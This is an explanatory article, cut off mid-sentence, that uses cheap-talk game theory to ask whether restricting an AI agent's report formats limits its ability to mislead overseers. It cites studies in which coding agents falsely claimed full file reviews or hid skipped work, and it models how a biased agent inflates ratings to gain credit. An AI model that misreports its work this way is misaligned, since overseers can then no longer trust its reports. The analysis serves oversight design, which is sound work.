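# Does restricting what an AI can say limit its capacity to deceive its overseers?

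## What it means to restrict what an AI can say

AI systems now carry out long tasks with nobody watching each step, and the people responsible for the work learn what happened mainly from the system's own report. Restricting what an AI can say means limiting the reports it can give, for instance to a few ratings, a template with set fields, or claims that come with evidence. Such limits reduce the ways an AI can inform people and may also reduce the ways it can mislead them. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the early 1980s in work on "cheap talk", meaning messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, bind no one, and can't be checked. Software developers impose such limits on language models every day, mostly for reasons unrelated to honesty.

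Suppose a coding agent, an AI that edits files and runs commands on its own, is asked to review 40 files and opens only 24. In free prose, it can report that it read 24 files and skipped the tests folder, or it can falsely claim that it read all 40. It can also report only that it found two defects in the payment code, which is true but leaves out the 16 unread files. If the agent must instead fill in a form, it might have one question, how much of the material it read, and three permitted ratings: low (up to a third), medium (up to two thirds) and high (more than two thirds). The true answer is medium. The agent can still answer falsely by choosing high, but it can no longer avoid the question or tell the reader which files it skipped.

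All three kinds of prose report are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks and compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in an explicit false claim of a full review, 27.5% left the gap undisclosed, and the rest admitted it. The form above would remove the option of saying nothing about the gap. Whether that helps depends on whether the agents that would have said nothing choose "medium" or "high" instead.

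The prose reports that an overseer gives up are often incomplete or inaccurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real development sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions and found that an agent's summary referred to about one in eleven of its actions.

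### The sender and the overseer

Game theorists model this situation with two players, a sender (here usually the AI) and a receiver (the overseer). The sender knows the state of the world, such as the share of the files it has read. The overseer does not, and starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each state is. The sender moves first and picks one message from the message space, the set of messages it can send. The overseer reads the message, revises the estimate and acts by accepting the work, ordering a second review or sending the work back. Both players then receive a payoff that depends on the state and the action. In cheap talk, the payoff depends on nothing else, so a false report does not in itself lower the sender's payoff. A restriction is any rule that shrinks the message space.

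A rational overseer revises the estimate by Bayes's rule, which weighs each state by how often the sender would have sent this message in it. In the data from Smyth and colleagues, 366 of the 1,140 runs were complete, so an overseer should put the chance of a complete review at 32% before reading the agent's report. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 incomplete runs. Even if it also did so in all 366 complete runs, only 366 of 775 such claims would be true, so reading one should raise the overseer's estimate to 47% at most. An overseer who took every claim literally would raise it to 100%. If the agent admits a gap, the estimate should fall to zero.

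How the overseer interprets messages depends on how the sender tends to use them, and a strategic sender chooses its messages based on how the overseer will interpret them. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each party, such that neither party would gain by changing only its own. Cheap talk sometimes has useful equilibria, but it always has a useless one, called babbling, in which the messages are unrelated to the state and the overseer ignores them.

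### Misreporting and deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) separates lying from deceiving, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. Every message with an accepted meaning picks out a set of states. The message is a lie if the actual state falls outside that set, true if it falls inside, and the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. For the agent that read 24 of 40 files, "high" is a lie, "medium" is true, and "I read 60% of the files" is the whole truth about the share. Whether a message is a lie does not depend on the reader's reaction or the sender's intention. Sobel does tie lying to what the speaker believes, but what an AI believes is often the point in dispute, so "misreport" is a safer word for a message that is false in its accepted meaning.

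Deception does require a reader. A message deceives, on Sobel's definition, if the sender had some other message available that would have given the receiver a more accurate belief. The exact condition is that message *m* is deceptive in a given state if there is another message *n* such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*,

where *p* is less than 1, *r* is a belief that gives the true state no chance at all, and the belief after *n* gives it some chance. Put the earlier numbers in. An agent skips files and claims a complete review, and the overseer now thinks it 53% likely that the review was incomplete and 47% likely that it was complete. An admission would have made the overseer certain that it was incomplete. The actual belief is therefore 0.53 of that correct certainty plus 0.47 of the opposite, wrong certainty. So *p* is 0.53 and the claim is deceptive,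 even though the overseer's statistics are perfectly right.

A lie does not always deceive. In Sobel's example, every referee inflates letters of recommendation and every reader knows by how much, so the letters are false but the readers end up with accurate beliefs. True statements can also deceive. The agent's remark about two defects in the payment code does so if it leaves the overseer thinking a full review more likely than they would have thought it after an admission. An overseer who ignores all reports cannot be deceived, which is one reason not to make the absence of deception the only goal.

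A restriction can also eliminate deception in Sobel's sense by removing the honest answer, because Sobel's test compares a message with the other messages available. If a designer removes "low" and "medium" from the form, leaving only "high", an agent that ticks "high" after reading 24 files no longer deceives anyone in this sense, because it had nothing better to send. The report is still false, and the overseer learns nothing from it.

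Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, measure deception differently, by comparing the belief the sender induces with the belief it would have induced by following its equilibrium strategy. Under this definition, a sender that follows the established convention deceives nobody, however vague or inflated the convention, and in their model no deception occurs in equilibrium. The definition works well for studying broken conventions, but Sobel's is more useful for studying restrictions because it makes explicit what else the sender could have said.

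### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is to allow fewer messages, for example by having the AI choose one of three ratings instead of writing a sentence. The only question is then how finely the overseer can still tell states apart.

A fixed format is a looser kind of restriction, and it may not limit the possible messages at all. A form with a single text box of unlimited length allows as many messages as free prose, while a form with four questions and three possible ratings for each allows 3⁴, or 81, sets of answers. The main effect of a format is to make the AI address certain subjects. Because a required field can't be left blank, the AI may invent a value when it has nothing to report.

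An overseer can limit which answers she will act on without changing the message space. If she treats "medium" and "high" the same way, the sender gains nothing by choosing one over the other, so the two are in effect merged. This works only if she commits in advance to how she will respond to each message and keeps to it even when a particular report tempts her to do otherwise.

Requiring evidence differs from all of these because what the agent can say then depends on what is true. Any agent can tick "high" on a form, whether or not it is accurate. But if the form also requires a line of text unique to each of 40 files, an agent that has opened only 24 of them must open the rest or guess to complete it. Economists study the pure version as a disclosure game, in which the sender may withhold information but cannot gain by making a false claim.

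### How developers enforce a form

A schema is a machine-readable template that fixes which fields an output must have and which values they may take. The developer can describe the schema in the prompt, and the model will usually comply. A stricter method, constrained decoding, makes it impossible for the model to produce output that doesn't fit the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that one model, after training on complicated schemas, matched the required format 93% of the time on the company's benchmark, and 100% of the time when constrained decoding was added.

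A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the schema into a grammar, works out after each token which ones may legally come next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then scales up what is left. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the step as

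P_C(token) = P(token) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other,

where Z is the total probability that the model had given to the permitted tokens.

Suppose the agent that read 24 files is filling in the coverage field. It gives "high" a probability of 0.50, "medium" 0.15 and "low" 0.05, and puts the remaining 0.30 on words that would begin an explanation of which files it skipped. The mask rules out those words, leaving a total probability Z of 0.70. Dividing by Z raises the three ratings to 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. The true rating becomes more likely, but the false rating "high" gains more probability, and the agent can no longer use the field to explain which files it skipped.

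Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer as long as the schema permits that answer. The invented example is consistent with their theorem, since the probability of "medium" rose from 0.15 to 0.21. But they count a correct answer in the wrong format as incorrect, which is reasonable when a program reads the output. Their accuracy score doesn't measure what an overseer loses when masking removes an explanation the overseer could have read.

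Masking guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without masking, four of them produced valid output between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time. With masking, all five reached 100%. Some content improved too, such as prices that a model had written as text instead of numbers. But when a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without masking, which was still valid under the schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the dangerous case "wrong answer, valid schema", and this kind of error is harder to notice than malformed output.

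In practice, companies combine the two methods. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the software masks tokens and adds an instruction that explains the format. A developer can require fields and list permitted values, but cannot set a numerical minimum or maximum. Both companies also let a refusal on safety grounds override the schema, so the message space usually contains one more message than the schema allows.

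### A shared example

The same numerical example can be used for each kind of restriction. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, say the share of the work that the AI has really done, with every value equally likely. The overseer picks an action on the same scale, the share she will credit. Her loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The AI's loss is the squared distance between the action and the sum of the state and *b*, where *b* is its bias, or how far above the state it wants the action to be. The example uses *b* = 0.04 for a mild conflict of interest and *b* = 0.3 for a strong one. If the true share is 0.6, the AI would like the overseer to credit 0.64 in the mild case and 0.9 in the strong one.

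Real work is not spread evenly like this, and nobody has measured *b* for a language model in these units. Smyth and colleagues did not instruct their agents to conceal anything. Training is a plausible source of bias. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator rewards the report rather than the work if it credits stated success without checking the records.

Two reference points are the same whatever the bias. If the overseer learns the exact state, she matches it and her loss is 0. If she gets no report, her best action is the average state, 0.5, and her expected loss is the average of (state − 0.5)² over the interval, which is 1/12, or 0.0833. This is a typical error of about 0.29, or 29 percentage points of the work. If she reads messages correctly, her expected loss is never above 1/12, because she can always ignore them.

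The overseer's loss and the number of false reports are two measures of a restriction, and they can give completely different results. The table compares the two reference points with an AI that reports a number equal to the truth plus its bias, capped at 1.

| Report | How the overseer reads it | False reports | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact truth | Believes it | None | 0 |
| No report | Acts on the average | None | 0.0833 |
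| Truth plus 0.04 | Believes it | Nearly all | 0.0016 |
| Truth plus 0.3 | Believes it | Nearly all | 0.0720 |
| Truth plus 0.3 | Corrects for the 0.3 | Nearly all | 0.0023 |

An AI that stays silent makes no false reports, but silence produces the worst loss in the table. An AI that always exaggerates slightly leaves even a gullible overseer about fifty times better off than silence does. Anyone who judges a restriction by false reports alone will therefore favour forms that leave the AI with nothing to say, so restrictions have to be judged by both false reports and loss.

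The apparent solution in the last row is unstable. An AI that expects the overseer to subtract 0.3 will add 0.6, she will learn to subtract more, and the numbers will lose their meaning. How much the AI can credibly convey in equilibrium depends on the size of its bias. With a bias of 0.04, it can still convey which of a few ranges the state falls in, but with a bias of 0.3 the only equilibrium is babbling, in which it conveys nothing.

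## A report limited to a fixed number of messages

If the overseer subtracts the AI's exaggeration, the AI exaggerates more. Replacing plain numbers with a more elaborate code doesn't help. If the overseer could work out from the messages exactly how much of the work was done, an AI with a bias of 0.04 that had done 0.60 of the work would do better by sending whatever an AI at 0.64 would send. The messages would then no longer reveal the exact amount.

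This argument holds only if the states are close together. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. An AI at 0 gains by posing as 1/4, because it then misses its preferred action by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias were less than half the gap between states, posing as the next state up would overshoot, and the AI would prefer the truth. So an AI with a bias of 0.04 would report honestly if the states were 0.1 apart. In a review of 40 files, they are 0.025 apart, which is too close together for honest reporting.

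Rounding the report to tenths does not have the same effect, because the AI still knows the unrounded figure. Suppose the overseer assumes the figure is the middle of whichever tenth the AI names. If the true figure is 0.57 and the AI wants the overseer to believe 0.61, it names the range from 0.6 to 0.7, because 0.61 is closer to 0.65 than to 0.55.

### Ranges instead of numbers

The AI can still credibly report which of a few ranges the state falls in. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that every equilibrium in a broad class of such games has this form. The sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval contains the true one. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

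Given any two actions it can bring about with its messages, the AI prefers the one closer to the state plus *b*. It therefore wants the lower action when the state is below a single switching point and the higher action when the state is above it, so the states that lead to any given action form an unbroken range. At the switching point, the AI's preferred action is halfway between the two actions, and the state is *b* below that. The lower action is an average of states below the switching point, so it is at least *b* below halfway, and the two actions are at least 2*b* apart. With *b* = 0.04, that allows at most 13 actions.

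The real maximum is four. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the algebra for uniform states and squared losses. The overseer's best response to a range is its midpoint. Call the boundaries *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to 1, and call the midpoint of the *i*-th range *q*ᵢ. An AI exactly at a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages on either side:

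*t*ᵢ + *b* = (*q*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ₊₁) / 2.

Writing the midpoints in terms of the boundaries and rearranging gives

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. An AI at a boundary would choose the higher message if the higher range were not so wide that its midpoint overshoots what the AI wants.

With *b* = 0.04 the ranges grow by 0.16 each time. If there are four and the first has length *x*, the lengths add up to 4*x* + 0.96. They must add up to 1, so *x* = 0.01 and the boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. As a check, an AI at 0.51 wants 0.55. The message below brings it 0.345 and the message above 0.755, and it misses by 0.205 either way. A fifth range would not fit, since the growth alone would take up 1.6. In general, *N* ranges fit only if

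*b* < 1 / (2*N*(*N* − 1)),

which means a bias below 0.25 for two ranges, 0.083 for three, 0.042 for four and 0.025 for five.

A bias of 0.3 is too large for even two messages to have different meanings. Solving the indifference condition for a single boundary gives *t* = −0.1, which is not a possible state. Even an AI that has done nothing wants 0.3, so it would rather join the upper group and receive about 0.5 than admit it has done nothing and receive about 0. That leaves only babbling, in which every message means the same thing.

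For the overseer's loss, a range of length *x* leaves a mean squared error of *x*²/12, and the state falls in that range with probability *x*. Adding up over *N* ranges gives

loss = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the mean squared error that *N* equal ranges would give, and the second is the error added by making them unequal. For *N* = 4 and *b* = 0.04, the terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080. They total 0.0132, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points of the work. Most of the error occurs when the share is high. When the AI reports poor progress, the overseer learns the share quite closely, but the most favourable message covers everything from 0.51 to 1.

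### The cost of a cap

If the form has only *k* ratings and *k* is four or more, the best equilibrium for a bias of 0.04 is unchanged, because the AI cannot credibly use more than four messages. If *k* is smaller, the loss is the same formula with *k* in place of *N*. The table gives the overseer's loss in the best equilibrium.

| Messages allowed | Honest AI (*b* = 0) | Mild conflict (*b* = 0.04) | Strong conflict (*b* = 0.3) |
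|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0.0132 | 0.0833 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0132 | 0.0833 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.0135 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0224 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

No entry falls as the cap tightens. In the middle column, going from four messages to three barely raises the entry, partly because of the value chosen for *b*. According to Jain and Roy, the gain from having *j* + 1 messages instead of *j* is (2*j* + 1)/3 times (τ² − *b*²), where τ is the bias at which the extra message stops being credible. For a fourth message, τ is 0.0417, just above the column's *b* of 0.04, and the message only separates the bottom 1% of states. The gain from the third message is 0.0089, about 28 times the gain from the fourth.

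Limiting the report to three ratings raises the loss by 0.0093 if the AI is honest, by 0.0003 if it is mildly biased, and by nothing if it is strongly biased. An honest AI limited to two ratings tells the overseer less (a loss of 0.0208) than a mildly biased one with no limit (0.0132). A designer who caps the report for fear that the AI is strongly biased therefore gains nothing if it is, and increases the loss most if it is honest.

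### Inflated ratings that fool nobody

The earlier form with three ratings has printed boundaries at one third and two thirds, but with a bias of 0.04, the equilibrium boundaries are lower, at 0.173 and 0.507. An agent that has read 24 of 40 files, a share of 0.6, therefore ticks "high", which is false by the printed boundaries. But the overseer knows how such agents use the form, so she takes "high" to mean "more than about half" and estimates the share at 0.753, the true average across all cases in which the agent ticks "high".

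The overseer knows only that the real share is between 0.507 and 1, but she is not fooled. Nor is the rating deceptive by Sobel's test, because no other rating on the form would have served her better. "Medium" would have convinced her that the share was between 0.173 and 0.507, which rules out the truth. On average she credits the AI with half the work, which is also the average share it has done. Inflating the ratings therefore brings the AI no extra credit overall, and even harms it. Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus *b*², so the AI's expected loss here is 0.0148 with no cap on the number of ratings. It would be 0.0016 if the overseer could see the real share.

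A cap does greatly affect how many ratings are false as labelled. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) finds that a sender with an upward bias and more messages than it needs will use only the highest ones, if both sides treat the messages as ordered. On a form that divides the scale into ten equal parts, one for each rating, the mildly biased AI would then give only ratings of 7 to 10.

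| Ratings on the form | AI moves up a rating at | False as labelled | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 90% | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 73% | 0.0132 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 32% | 0.0135 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 8% | 0.0224 |
| 1 | never | 0% | 0.0833 |

Reducing the number of ratings from ten to three removes nearly two thirds of the false reports with almost no loss of information. This doesn't help the overseer in the model, because those false reports never misled her. It could matter a lot to anyone else who sees the form and takes the labels literally.

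Grades in finance have widened in this way. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) cites Griffin and Tang's study of 916 collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debt sold in slices) issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, a major rating agency gave its top grade to 75.5% of each deal, while its own model supported that grade for 63.4%. The top grade had therefore widened, but these figures don't show whether buyers discounted it correctly.

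Correct discounting depends on the overseer knowing the AI's bias. Suppose she reads the three ratings as though the bias were 0.04 when it is really 0.3. The AI never ticks "low", ticks "medium" if the state is below 0.247, and ticks "high" otherwise. She is fooled into crediting 0.65 of the work on average, when the true average is 0.5. Yet her loss is only 0.061, less than the 0.0833 she would lose if she knew the true bias and the game became babbling. This is because her mistaken readings stay fixed while the AI adapts to them. An overseer can deliberately get a similar benefit by fixing her readings in advance.

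Jain and Roy find that the formulas still hold when the bias depends on something neither party knows yet, such as future demand for a product, if the expected bias replaces *b*. An overseer can then change how many messages are credible without changing the form, by choosing how much information about the conflict to publish. In their main example, a manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build and wants more of it when demand is strong. If headquarters publishes everything it learns about demand, the manager can credibly make five distinctions after weak news and none after strong news. The best policy is to publish deliberately vaguer reports, so that the manager can make four distinctions after one report and two after the other. A bias that only the sender knows is a different problem, and in some earlier models that Jain and Roy survey, the receiver does better if it stays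 hidden.

The bleak result for strong conflict also depends on having only one quantity to report. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can't credibly praise both, but it can credibly say which is better, since it gains the same from either sale. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off too. By the same logic, an agent that only wants as much credit as possible could still credibly tell an overseer which of two modules it tested more thoroughly. A form that allows only a single overall rating would leave out that comparison. The comparison is fragile, though, because when the seller gains the same from either sale, any slight private preference will decide which good it calls better.

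### How many messages are ever needed

If two messages lead the overseer to the same action, one of them is redundant, so an AI needs no more messages than the overseer has distinct responses. If the overseer only ever accepts the work, orders a second review or sends it back, and never randomises among these, three messages are enough.

When the number of possible states is finite, the number of messages needed has an upper limit that does not depend on the actions. Heumann (2020), in *On the cardinality of the message space in sender–receiver games*, shows that with |T| states and one receiver, |T| + 1 messages are enough to reach every pair of payoffs that any equilibrium can produce. For equilibria in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse, |T| messages are enough. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, likewise find that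 the sender's best equilibrium never needs more messages than there are states.

If only the number of files the agent opened matters in the 40-file review, there are 41 states, and a form with 42 entries can do everything free prose can. If it matters which files the agent opened, there are 2⁴⁰ states, more than a trillion, and the bound is too large to be useful. Heumann proves that no such bound exists when two informed senders report to one overseer at the same time. A limit that is harmless for one AI's report may therefore exclude something useful when two AIs report on the same work.

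These bounds give a sufficient number of messages but don't show how informative the result will be. The shared example has a simple formula because it uses a single ordered scale. Babichenko and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary finite sets of states and actions, even deciding whether the overseer can do better than babbling is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

### An AI that binds itself to a reporting rule

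So far the AI has chosen its message after seeing the state, and this is why it exaggerates. Suppose instead that it must choose a reporting rule before the work begins and then follow it. For a coding agent, the rule could be a script that computes the rating from the log of opened files, using thresholds the agent chose. Economists call this model Bayesian persuasion.

In the shared example, commitment removes the problem of bias. Whatever rule the AI chooses, a rational overseer credits the right amount on average, so the AI can't raise its average credit. It can only reduce the overseer's error in individual cases, so both parties want the most precise rule available. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) derives the best rule for a designer with a continuous state and a limited number of signals. When all states are equally likely and losses are squared, its conditions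 put each boundary halfway between the neighbouring signals and each signal in the middle of its range, so all ranges have the same length. With *k* messages, the overseer's loss is 1/(12*k*²), even if *b* is 0.3. A committed AI therefore belongs in the honest AI's column of the table, where a cap does the most harm. A second message reduces the overseer's loss by 0.0625, a third by 0.0116 and a fourth by 0.0041, and every further message reduces it by a smaller amount.

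Aybas and Turkel allow the sender's aims to differ from the receiver's in any way, with finitely many states and *k* messages, and ask what one more message is worth to the sender. If payoffs are measured from the sender's worst outcome, the gain is at most 2/(*k* − 1) times what the sender already gets. A third message can at most triple the sender's payoff, and an eleventh can add at most 22%. The proof takes the best rule with *k* + 1 messages and merges the two messages that contribute least to the sender's payoff. Those two account for at most 2/(*k* + 1) of the total, so the merged rule, which uses only *k* messages, keeps the rest. They also show that some games reach the bound, so it can't be tightened in general.

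That bound applies to the sender's gain, and the overseer's gain can be quite different. One of their numerical cases fits a debugging agent. A fault has three possible causes, A with probability 1/2 and B and C with 1/4 each. The overseer gains 0.25 from applying the right fix, loses 1 from applying a wrong one, and gains nothing if she doesn't act, so she applies a fix only if she is at least 80% sure of the cause. The agent wants her to apply a fix, whether or not it is the right one.

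With three messages, the agent can name the cause every time, so the overseer always applies the right fix and gains 0.25. With two messages, the agent's best rule is to say "A" whenever the cause is A and also a quarter of the time when it is B or C. "A" is then right exactly 80% of the time, which is just enough to make her act. She applies a fix 62.5% of the time, never the right one for B or C, and on average gains nothing. She would have gained 0.125 if the agent had said "A" only when the cause was A. The cap gives the agent a reason to blur its report, because with three messages she already acts every time and the agent has nothing to gain by blurring.

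Aybas and Turkel find the same pattern throughout this class of games. A committed sender with too few messages uses them for the likeliest states and pools the rare ones. If the rare states are serious failures, an overseer should not want them pooled.

### Whether a cap can lead to a better equilibrium

All the comparisons above assume that the parties reach the most informative equilibrium they can. Real parties might get stuck in a worse one, and a short list of ratings might make it easier for them to settle on a useful reading. If so, a cap could help in practice even though it never helps in the best case.

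Limiting the number of ratings does not rule out babbling, in which the AI picks ratings at random and the overseer ignores them. The overseer is right to ignore random ratings, and the AI loses nothing by picking at random when the overseer ignores them. This can happen with any number of ratings, and with only one rating nothing else is possible.

Theorists have reasons to expect the informative equilibrium, but a cap can weaken them. One standard criterion, which Wolitzky credits to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, rejects an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would rather prove that it is in that state. The rationale is that a sender known to exaggerate upwards should be believed when it confesses to the lowest state. Under babbling, a mildly biased AI that has done no work receives 0.5 but wants 0.04, so it would rather confess and receive 0. In the equilibrium with four ranges it receives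 0.005, which it prefers to 0, and this is the only equilibrium that passes. If the form is capped at three ratings, the same AI receives 0.087. That is further from 0.04 than 0 is, so the AI would rather confess, but the form has no entry for that. No equilibrium passes under the cap, so the criterion no longer gives a reason to expect an informative one.

Gordon and colleagues give a different reason. They assume that both sides rank the messages in the same order and never use them in a way that contradicts it. They then repeatedly delete any strategy that is sometimes worse than another strategy and never better. Under a condition that the shared example meets, only the most informative equilibrium survives, and parties who keep adjusting to each other's last move also reach it.

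If the overseer of an AI using the three-rating form starts by taking the labels at face value, a mildly biased AI responds by lowering its switching points from 0.333 and 0.667 to 0.293 and 0.627. She then adjusts how she interprets the ratings, the AI adjusts again, and each round moves the switching points a quarter of the remaining distance to their equilibrium at 0.173 and 0.507. With strong bias, the AI ticks "high" in every state after only four rounds. In the mild case, it helps that everyone knows "high" is above "medium". Percentages written in free prose also have an order, so this is not an argument for having fewer messages.

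Blume, DeJong and Sprinkle (2008), in *The Effect of Message Space Size on Learning and Outcomes*, tested how the number of available messages affects communication. Their human subjects played sender–receiver games with initially meaningless messages, which gradually acquired meaning through play. In a game where the two sides' interests partly agreed, pairs with two messages settled on an outcome in which receivers could not tell some sender types apart. With three or four messages, the most common outcome was that receivers could distinguish every type, which counts against a tight cap. However, receivers failed to distinguish types more often with four messages than with three, which gives some support to removing ratings that nobody needs.

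A penalty for sending a particular message can improve communication where a cap on the number of messages cannot. In *Not so cheap talk*, Hertel and Smith (2012) give each message a different penalty for the sender and find cases in which higher penalties improve communication. Suppose that the form has two ratings, that the AI's bias is 0.3, and that ticking "high" adds 0.3 to the AI's loss, perhaps through extra work. At a state of 0.5 the AI wants 0.8. "Low" gets it 0.25, for a loss of 0.3025, and "high" gets it 0.75, for a loss of 0.0025 before the penalty. The penalty exactly cancels the difference, so the AI switches ratings at 0.5 and the overseer's loss drops from 0.0833 to 0.0208. Babbling remains possible, with the AI always choosing the rating with the lower penalty. The same penalty would also stop an honest AI from conveying anything. For an honest AI to switch ratings at some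 state, "high" would have to reduce its loss at that state by exactly 0.3 before the penalty. Because the overseer takes each rating to mean the middle of its range, the reduction is never more than 0.25, wherever the switching point lies.

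## An overseer who commits in advance to how each answer will be read

The spiral of exaggeration and discounting stops if the overseer commits in advance to how she will respond to each answer. Suppose she commits to crediting the AI with whatever share of the work it reports. For an AI with a bias of 0.04 that has done 0.50 of the work, the best credit is 0.54, so it reports 0.54. Reporting 0.58 would earn it more credit than is best for it. The exaggeration stays constant, so anyone who knows the bias, including the overseer, can work out from the report the exact share it did. But she has promised to credit the reported share anyway.

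Software often provides such a commitment without anyone making a promise. A script that releases payment in proportion to the coverage field of a form treats 0.54 the same way however inflated earlier reports were. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Schelling with the idea of commitment devices, such as an agent with irreversible instructions. A script is such an agent only while nobody edits it. If a team recalibrates the script whenever it notices inflated figures, and the AI's training responds to the new settings, the limits of cheap talk apply again.

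A credulous reader acts as an overseer following the script would. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, modelled readers who take a message to be the truth and act on it. Because these readers respond to the literal message, too much exaggeration hurts the sender, which turns cheap talk into what the paper calls costly talk. But the credulous reader is deceived, whereas the committed overseer knows that the figure is too high and credits it anyway.

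### Equal labels read literally

If the scale is divided into *k* equal ranges, each with its own label, and the reader treats the state as the middle of whichever range the AI names, the AI names the range that contains the state plus *b*, or the top range if that sum is above 1. When *b* is no larger than 1/*k*, the AI misreports only states within *b* below one of the *k* − 1 inner boundaries, which make up a share (*k* − 1)*b* of all states. With three labels and a bias of 0.04, it misreports states from 0.293 to 0.333 and from 0.627 to 0.667, or 8% of the total.

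The overseer's loss is

1/(12*k*²) + (1 − 1/*k*)*b*².

The first term is the rounding error that *k* equal ranges would leave if every report were true. Misreporting adds *b*²/*k* at each of the *k* − 1 boundaries, which gives the second term.

If the AI can report any number from 0 to 1, it adds *b* to the truth wherever the scale allows, and the loss is *b*² − 2*b*³/3. The loss is slightly less than *b*² because the AI can't exaggerate by the full amount near the top of the scale.

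| Form | False reports, *b* = 0.04 | Loss, *b* = 0.04 | False reports, *b* = 0.3 | Loss, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Nearly all | 0.0016 | Nearly all | 0.0720 |
| 10 labels | 36% | 0.0023 | 90% | 0.0688 |
| 3 labels | 8% | 0.0103 | 60% | 0.0693 |
| 2 labels | 4% | 0.0216 | 30% | 0.0658 |
| 1 label | None | 0.0833 | None | 0.0833 |

With mild conflict, a form with two labels cuts false reports to 4% but makes the loss about fourteen times as large. With strong conflict, the same form reduces both false reports and the loss. By contrast, a cap never lowered a rational reader's loss in the best equilibrium of cheap talk. Under strong conflict, a rational reader would also do worse than the literal one, since her loss from babbling is 0.0833.

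### When only some readers are credulous

A report can have both credulous and sophisticated readers, such as a script that acts on the number and an auditor who corrects it. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, analyzed this case under the assumptions of the shared example. Let α be the chance that the reader is credulous, and suppose the AI inflates every report by *c*, which a sophisticated reader subtracts.

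If the AI adds a little more, it gains with the sophisticated reader, who credits *b* less than the AI wants, and loses with the credulous reader, who already credits *c* − *b* more than the AI wants. The gain and loss balance when (1 − α)*b* = α(*c* − *b*), which gives *c* = *b*/α.

With a bias of 0.04 and equal chances of a sophisticated or a credulous reader, the AI therefore inflates by 0.08. The sophisticated reader recovers the exact state, and the credulous one overestimates it by 0.08. Away from the top of the scale, the average loss is *b*²/α, or 0.0032. That is twice what it would be if every reader were credulous, because the AI exaggerates more when fewer readers are credulous. Near the top, the inflated number would exceed the scale's maximum, so the AI can reveal only which of a few ranges the state is in.

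Warning credulous readers about biased reports can therefore backfire. Ottaviani and Squintani find that when fewer readers are credulous, the AI fully reveals a narrower range of states. Reducing the AI's bias widens that range, so they consider measures aimed at the sender less dangerous.

### Accepting any answer up to a ceiling

Equal labels are only one way to fix the readings, and economists have looked for the best way since Holmström posed the problem in 1977. They call it delegation, because the overseer in effect offers the AI a menu of actions and lets it pick. A form with two labels, read literally, is a menu of two credits. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) quotes Holmström's point that offering a menu is the same as asking for information and promising to act on it in a particular way.

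The simplest menu allows every decision, so the overseer accepts whatever answer she is given. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that an overseer does better by handing over the decision than by communicating, as long as the conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the shared example with mild conflict, her loss is 0.0016 if she accepts every number, compared with 0.0132 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

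Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied decision makers who can commit to a rule as well as those who can't, and their work covers the uniform case. When the bias is constant, the best rule is to accept any answer up to a ceiling and to treat anything higher as if it were the ceiling. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the condition that fixes its height. Let *t* be the state at which the AI's preferred credit reaches the ceiling. The ceiling should be the credit that the overseer would choose if she knew only that the state was at least *t*:

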